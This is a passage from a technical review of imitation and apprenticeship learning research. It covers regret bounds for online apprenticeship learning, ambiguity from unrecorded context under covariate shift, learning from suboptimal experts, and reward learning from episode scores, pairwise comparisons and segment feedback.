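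Q(s,a) is the total reward the learner expects from taking action a in state s and then following its current policy. d_E(s,a) and d(s,a) are the probabilities that the expert and the learner, respectively, are in state s and take action a at a given step of the episode, and η and η′ are step sizes. If the learner chooses equally often between two actions with values of 3 and 2, and η is 0.5, the new probabilities are 62% and 38%, whereas solving the MDP outright would give 100% and 0%. If the expert takes an action in 40% of episodes and the learner takes it in 10%, an η′ of 0.5 raises the action's reward by 0.15.

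Both updates are forms of mirror descent, which improves a solution while penalising large departures from the current one. Shani, Mannor and Yonathan Efroni had shown in 2020 that TRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, is also a version of mirror descent.

The proof combines two guarantees. The policy updates ensure that the learner does almost as well as the expert on the sequence of rewards it faces. The reward updates ensure that this sequence is almost as unfavourable to the learner as the worst single reward. The learner therefore does almost as well as the expert under the worst reward.

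OAL also has to learn the transition probabilities. It adds an exploration bonus to each action's reward, which makes unfamiliar actions attractive. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so after 100 tries it is a tenth of what it was after one.

For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret with N demonstrations is at most of the order of

√(H⁴S²AK) + √(H³SAK²/N).

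Dividing by K gives the average shortfall per episode, √(H⁴S²A/K) + √(H³SA/N). The first term shrinks as K grows, at the same rate as in reinforcement learning with a known reward. The second term comes from estimating the expert's behaviour from a finite sample, and only more demonstrations reduce it. It becomes the larger term once K exceeds H × S × N, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The theorem covers every reward function that assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each state, action and step, which is the broadest possible set of bounded rewards. The designer doesn't have to choose features, but having more candidate rewards makes it easier to draw wrong conclusions from a small sample. Shani and colleagues noted that a narrower set could generalise better from few demonstrations, although keeping the reward inside it may take more computation.

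### Whether an apprentice should explore

In 2005, Abbeel and Ng argued that an apprentice learning from an expert's demonstrations does not need to explore, but their result required many demonstrations, on the order of 1/ε³. Shani and colleagues tested whether exploration is needed on a chain with 32 steps and two states. The expert always tries to stay in the first state, but each attempt may fail, and a learner that drops into the second state stays there for the rest of the episode.

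Over 10,000 episodes, OAL had lower regret with the exploration bonus than without it, for every number of demonstrations and failure rate tested. Using the demonstrations to initialise the transition estimates helped almost as much when failures were rare, but little when they were common. For example, if each attempt failed 10% of the time, fewer than 4% of demonstrations would still be in the first state at the last step, so they would contain little information about late decisions. This chain is a standard type of hard exploration problem, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

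The theoretical bound is loose on this chain. Without constants and logarithms, its practice part alone allows an average shortfall of 29 per episode after 10,000 episodes, out of a possible 32.

In another test, the expert moved to the same place from each of 50 possible starting states. Behavioural cloning acted at random from any starting state missing from the demonstrations. OAL, which began with the cloned policy, learned to reach the place where every demonstration ended. Its regret was much lower than behavioural cloning's when there were few demonstrations, but the difference almost vanished once the demonstrations covered most starting states.

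### Linear rewards on simulated robots

For larger problems, Shani and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and dropped the exploration bonus. They tested this version on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator used for many standard control tasks, with ten demonstrations per task and five runs. The reward was either a neural network or a weighted sum of state features.

The linear reward did almost as well as the neural one, although Ho and Ermon had seen AL's reliance on a fixed form of reward as its main weakness. Shani and colleagues pointed out that a linear reward can lead to a good policy even when the true reward is not linear. A linear reward is also easier to inspect and faster to compute.

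They describe OAL as "comparable to GAIL" in their introduction but say in the experiments section that it outperforms GAIL. The evidence better supports the first claim. GAIL did badly on Humanoid, where Ho and Ermon had used more demonstrations and more practice. The neural version of OAL also had a penalty that kept its reward smooth, and GAIL did not. In a separate test on one task, this penalty made both methods more stable, though it may have slowed GAIL down. Changing the algorithm that updates the policy also made a large difference to all the methods.

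### Many methods, one game

In their 2021 paper on convex MDPs, Zahavy and colleagues described these methods as versions of one game. A convex MDP replaces total reward with a convex function of how often the policy visits each state and action. AL is one case, with the distance to the expert as the function to minimise. Another is exploring all states as evenly as possible. The methods differ in how they update the reward and the policy:

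| Method | Reward in each round | Policy in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Projection algorithm | Best response to the average of past policies | Full solution of the MDP |
| Multiplicative weights | Small step | Full solution of the MDP |
| COIRL | Small step | Full solution of the MDP |
| OAL | Small step | Small step |
| GAIL | Best response to the average of past policies | Small step |

They also proved that some convex MDPs have no fixed reward whose optimal policies are exactly the solutions. In the household robot example, apart from the all-zero reward, only equal positive weights on sweeping and fetching make the expert optimal. Sweeping all day is just as good under those weights, so no fixed linear reward singles out the half-and-half mixture. The game reaches the mixture by changing the weights whenever the learner does too much of one task. The reward at any moment therefore corrects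 the learner's latest imbalance and does not represent the expert's goal.

### Tighter bounds since 2022

*Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of demonstrations needed when the expert is deterministic. Its method needs on the order of H^(3/2)S/ε demonstrations, compared with H³SA/ε² for OAL. On the 32-step chain, keeping the shortfall within 1 per episode would take about 360 demonstrations instead of 131,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

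Other papers removed the dependence on the number of states by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024) uses a similar split between policy and reward updates. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) covers learners that see only the features of the expert's states, not the expert's actions. It gives the first bound for this case in which the required amounts of practice and demonstrations both grow as 1/ε².

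In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) showed that the requirements fall when total rewards vary little from run to run. They also proved that, with few demonstrations, their method needs close to the minimum possible amount of practice. Like Baram and Mannor's MGAIL, the method learns a model of the environment. With 64 demonstrations on Humanoid, it scored 5,816, close to the expert's 5,885, while GAIL scored 1,614. On the simpler Walker task, another recent method did slightly better.

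Their analysis also shows when learning through rewards takes fewer demonstrations than cloning. The number it needs depends on the size of the set of candidate rewards, while the number cloning needs depends on the size of the set of candidate policies. If only one reward is possible, learning through rewards needs no demonstrations. Cloning needs fewer when the expert follows a simple, deterministic policy in a very random environment, because it only has to copy the expert's actions, not the frequencies of the states that follow.

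### Matching more than the average

All these guarantees concern averages. A robot that spends half its days only sweeping and the other half only fetching matches the household expert's feature expectations exactly. But an owner who cares only about sweeping gets a reward of 0 or 1 on any given day instead of a steady 0.5.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, therefore tried to match the whole distribution of total reward. They measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which outcomes must shift to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is 0.5 for the two robots, although their average total rewards are equal.

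People often take risks according to how well they have done so far, so a policy that depends only on the current state and time step may be unable to match an expert's distribution. Lazzati and Metelli made the policy also depend on the reward accumulated so far, rounded to limit the number of cases. In 50 random MDPs with 10,000 demonstrations each, this reduced the mismatch of behavioural cloning from 0.068 to 0.005. When the expert ignored the past, ordinary cloning was slightly better.

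Their algorithms require the expert's reward, which is unknown in apprenticeship learning. They proved that when the reward is unknown but the transition probabilities are known, on the order of SAH³/ε² demonstrations are enough to match the distribution under every candidate reward. This is the same order as the demonstration part of OAL's bound, which covers only the average. But they have no practical algorithm for finding a policy that achieves this match.

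## What demonstrations leave undetermined, and learning from feedback, since 2021

COIRL relied on demonstrations that include the context, such as a patient's age. Real records often omit it, because of privacy rules or because the expert acted on something nobody wrote down. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues studied a learner that sees the context of each new case but has only the states and actions from the expert's cases. They assumed the expert knew the context and acted optimally. The learner can practise in the environment, at first without a reward.

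### Different policies, same record

When the contexts are missing, methods such as GAIL can match the expert's visit frequencies only on average over the contexts. Tennenholtz and colleagues define the ambiguity set as all deterministic policies π′ for which

d_o(s,a; π′) = d_e(s,a; π_E) for every state s and action a.

The left side is how often π′ takes action a in state s, averaged over the contexts the learner meets. The right side is the same frequency for the expert, averaged over the contexts the expert met.

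In an invented example, a care robot offers patients a cup on their left or their right. It earns a reward of 1 if the cup is on the side of the patient's stronger hand and 0 otherwise. The demonstrations record the side on which the expert offered the cup but not which of the patient's hands was stronger. If 70% of the expert's patients had a stronger right hand, 70% of the recorded cups are on the right.

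When contexts are equally common in both settings, the ambiguity set contains the expert's policy. It may also contain other policies, and Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that each of them is optimal under some reward, so the demonstrations cannot rule any of them out. If 70% of the robot's own patients are also right-handed, only the expert's policy offers 70% of cups on the right. If half the patients in each setting are right-handed, the reversed policy, which always offers the cup on the weaker side, fits the demonstrations equally well but earns no reward. Choosing between the two policies at random for each patient earns half the maximum reward on average.

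The problem is worse under covariate shift, when the mix of contexts differs between the two settings. Suppose one expert matches the cup to the stronger hand, and 70% of this expert's patients are right-handed. Another always offers the cup on the weaker side, perhaps to exercise that arm, and 30% of this expert's patients are right-handed. Both leave a record of 70% of cups on the right and 30% on the left. Without information about the expert's patients or aim, a learner cannot determine which expert produced the record. If it copies the wrong expert, it gets no reward from any patient.

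Matching frequencies can even favour the wrong policy. Suppose the first expert made the recordings, but only 30% of the robot's own patients are right-handed. The expert's rule would then put 30% of cups on the right, while the reversed rule would put 70% there, as in the recordings. A robot that matches frequencies would therefore learn the reversed rule and get a perfect imitation score.

Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that such a pair of experts exists whenever the context does not affect the transitions and there are at least as many contexts as actions. They concluded that the data are useless for imitation unless the learner knows more about the reward or the expert's contexts. But a little knowledge may be enough. For example, a robot that knows most of the expert's patients were right-handed can discard the reversed policy.

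Imitation is safer when the context affects the transitions but not the reward, because policies with the same frequencies then earn the same total reward. In a test on a 15 × 15 grid, the recordings omitted the positions of the walls, the goal and a mine. The learner's results changed little when the proportions of the different wall layouts changed.

Tennenholtz and colleagues state that every policy in the ambiguity set is optimal in this case, provided that the expert's recordings include every context the learner meets. Their proof shows only that the learner earns as much as the expert did. Suppose walls block the goal in half of the expert's episodes, and the expert waits in a corner when that happens. A learner whose layouts are all open could match the recordings by going to the goal in half of its episodes and to the corner in the rest, earning only half of what it could. The claim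 does hold if each context is as common for the learner as it was for the expert.

### Using the recordings together with a reward

A learner that also receives the true reward while practising can use the demonstrations as a guide. Tennenholtz and colleagues maximise the reward minus a penalty for departing from the expert's frequencies. Under covariate shift, a plain penalty would push the robot towards placing 70% of cups on the right even if most of its patients were left-handed.

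Their remedy, corrective trajectory sampling, gives whole recordings different weights before making the comparison. Each recording comes from a single context, so reweighting recordings changes the mix of contexts, even when the context of each recording is unknown. If 30% of the robot's patients are right-handed, the method can count each right-side recording 3/7 times and each left-side recording 7/3 times. The weighted recordings are then 30% right-side and 70% left-side, so the correct policy incurs no penalty. The reversed policy also incurs none, because it matches the recordings under their original weights. The choice between the two policies therefore depends on the reward.

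The algorithm searches for the weights that bring the recordings closest to the learner's current behaviour, then improves the policy on the reward minus the penalty. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that a version using exact frequencies gets within ε of the best solution with on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. The proof, which builds on Zahavy and colleagues' work on convex MDPs, does not show that demonstrations speed up learning.

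They tested this in simulations where a robot fed, bathed or dressed patients or gave them a drink. The missing context included the patient's gender, size, impairment and preferences about touch. They drew 30% of the expert's patients from a different population in one condition and 80% in another. One such population was 80% male instead of 30%, and 70% of its patients had a tremor instead of 20%. In the dressing task, which requires bringing a sleeve to the patient's hand, the robot did not learn to perform well when it ignored the shift.

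Learning with demonstrations worked better than learning from the reward alone in all four tasks, over five runs each, even without the correction. Demonstrations were especially valuable in this set-up because the expert had learned from a reward that included the distance to the goal, which the learner's reward left out.

A second simulation recommended lists of ten documents to users with 20 features. The 100 expert recordings did not include these features. Pure imitation reached the optimal score without a shift, but scored lower as the shift grew. At the largest shift, the first feature averaged 0.71 instead of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last averaged 0.27 instead of 0.71. Imitation then produced a catastrophic policy while appearing to succeed by its own measure, as in the cup example. Tennenholtz and colleagues noted that these user populations were not necessarily realistic.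 When the learner had access to a reward, it benefited from the recordings despite a strong shift.

Later work considers learners that never see the context. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish variables that only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees. The noise can create misleading correlations between states and actions, and their method removes these with a statistical technique that uses earlier parts of the episode. The method outperformed earlier ones on simulated robots. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses the episode's history to infer what the expert saw. This requires a history that contains clues to what the expert saw, and the one-step cup example has no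 such history.

### When the expert is not optimal

The recordings of cups could also come from an expert who wanted to use the stronger side and consistently got it wrong. In general, someone who maximises a reward r behaves exactly like someone who minimises −r, so inferring a person's aims from their behaviour requires an assumption about how well they pursue them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that even a slightly wrong model of the expert can lead to a very wrong reward.

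Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, replaced the assumption that people act optimally with a weaker one, that they aim for results they find acceptable. A novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be content not to have crashed. The learner is not given the novice's standard, but it can try to beat the demonstration on every feature that counts against a landing, such as distance from the pad and rotation. If it succeeds, its landing is better under every reward that penalises those features, and so meets the novice's standard.

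For each feature, Shah and colleagues measure the learner's shortfall as

max(0, α(f_learner − f_demo) + 1),

which reaches zero only when the learner beats the demonstration by a margin of 1/α. If α = 1, the demonstration lands 2 metres from the pad and the learner lands 0.5 metres from it, the shortfall is zero. If their rotation speeds are 1 and 0.8, the shortfall is 0.8, because the learner is better by less than the margin.

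In experiments, this method surpassed demonstrations on every feature much more often than existing methods did, and its true rewards were competitive. Like Syed and Schapire's method, it requires the designer to know which features are bad. That knowledge also rules out the possibility that the novice was trying to crash. A single policy may still be unable to beat both a fast, rough demonstration and a slow, smooth one.

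### Scores for whole episodes

Mannor has also worked on learning rewards from judgements of the learner's own behaviour. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, argued that reinforcement learning is hard to use in practice partly because it needs a reward at every step. A person asked to score every action of a self-driving car might refuse, and users of an interface might rate it more harshly if it kept asking them questions. Efroni and colleagues described hand-engineering a reward as a heuristic way around this problem, and preferred to use weaker feedback instead.

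In their model, the learner knows which actions it took in which states and receives one score per episode, equal to the sum of the rewards at all steps plus random noise. It estimates the rewards by least squares, choosing the values that best reproduce all the scores. Suppose a household robot sweeps three times and fetches once in one episode, for a score of 2.0, then sweeps once and fetches three times in the next, for 2.8. Without noise, the only rewards that fit are 0.4 for sweeping and 0.8 for fetching. These scores rule out the all-zero reward, which fits any demonstration but would predict a score of zero.

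The robot has to vary its behaviour to separate the two rewards. Efroni and colleagues therefore add random noise to the reward estimates, with more noise where data are scarce, and follow the policy that is best under the noisy estimates. When the transitions are also unknown, the regret over K episodes is at most of the order of S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K, for S states, A actions and H steps per episode, so the bound on the average shortfall per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The theory assumes that the scores are sums of fixed rewards, but a person's overall impression of a drive may not be such a sum.

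### Comparisons between two attempts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ChatGPT made famous, often uses comparisons instead of scores. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) asked why RLHF needs so little human input in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*. Earlier experiments had solved complex tasks with human feedback on fewer than 1% of the learner's interactions.

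They assume that a person comparing trajectories with total rewards R₁ and R₂ prefers the first with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))).

If the first option's reward is higher by 1, the person chooses it 73% of the time. Doubling all the rewards raises this to 88%, so comparisons can reveal the scale of the reward, but optimal demonstrations cannot. This works only if the formula describes how people choose.

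In each phase, the algorithm collects comparisons between its own trajectories and those of a fixed baseline policy. It estimates the reward from them, then updates the policy T times without collecting more comparisons. An exploration bonus leads it to unfamiliar states, which later comparisons then cover. Du and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy if the reward is linear in known features, the baseline makes the comparisons informative enough, and the features can represent the policies' values well. They also give a version for small neural networks, with additional approximation errors.

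They calculate that the number of comparisons is about 1/T of the number of samples, because each policy update needs about as many samples as one phase needs comparisons. But this calculation leaves out a term in their own bound that can grow exponentially with the total reward of a trajectory. The term increases the error from comparisons but not the error from policy updates, so long trajectories could need far more comparisons than this ratio implies.

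The number of comparisons can be large even when it is a small fraction of the number of trajectories. With T = 100, the settings of their experiment imply 75,000 comparisons and about 15 million trajectories, a ratio of 0.5%. The environment had only 22 states and five actions, so this amounts to about 680 comparisons for each unknown reward.

### Judging part of an episode

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied how often a person should give feedback. They divided an episode of H steps into m equal segments and considered feedback on each segment as either the sum of its rewards plus noise, or a thumbs up or down. A segment with total reward R gets a thumbs up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−R)).

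With thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, the number of segments has a large effect on regret. The upper bound on regret contains the factor e^(H·r_max/(2m)), where H is the number of steps per episode, m is the number of segments, and r_max is the largest possible reward per step. A lower bound shows that a factor of nearly this size is unavoidable in the worst case. The table compares a perfect segment with one that earns 10% less, using the values from the paper's experiments, H = 100 and r_max = 0.5.

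| Segments per episode | Reward of a perfect segment | Chance of a thumbs up, perfect | Chance of a thumbs up, 10% less | Factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 72 billion |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.988% | 148 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 92.4% | 90.5% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 61.1% | 1.3 |

A good episode rated as a whole almost always gets a thumbs up, even if it is slightly flawed, so the learner cannot tell which actions to improve. Short segments get mixed ratings, which give the learner more information. In simulations with nine states and 30,000 episodes, regret rose steeply as the number of segments fell from 20 to one.

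With sums, the number of segments hardly matters, so someone who can give an accurate total gains little by scoring every step. More segments provide more observations, but each covers less of the episode, and these effects cancel because the learner only needs to predict totals for whole episodes. When the transitions are known, the regret is at most on the order of SA√(HK), which improves on Efroni and colleagues' result by a factor of √H.

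The result for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback depends on a fixed standard, under which any segment with a large positive reward gets a thumbs up. People may not judge this way. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that MacGlashan and colleagues found that trainers judge an action by whether it improves on what the learner currently does. A trainer whose standard rises with the learner's skill could keep giving mixed, informative feedback on long episodes. But the same behaviour would then get a thumbs up early in training and a thumbs down later, and a method that assumes a fixed reward would interpret the change incorrectly.

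*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which Mannor again co-authored, extended the theory to large environments where rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. The exponential factor remains for thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. When the feedback is the sum of rewards in each segment and the transitions are known, the regret is on the order of d√(HK), regardless of the number of segments.

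Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to divide each episode and found that equal segments give the best bound for thumbs. They proved only an upper bound for this case, so a different division could still do better. Their model assumes that people judge any segment equally reliably. The 2025 paper had suggested segments that people find easy to assess, such as crossing an intersection or parking, but equal segments could cut a parking manoeuvre in half.
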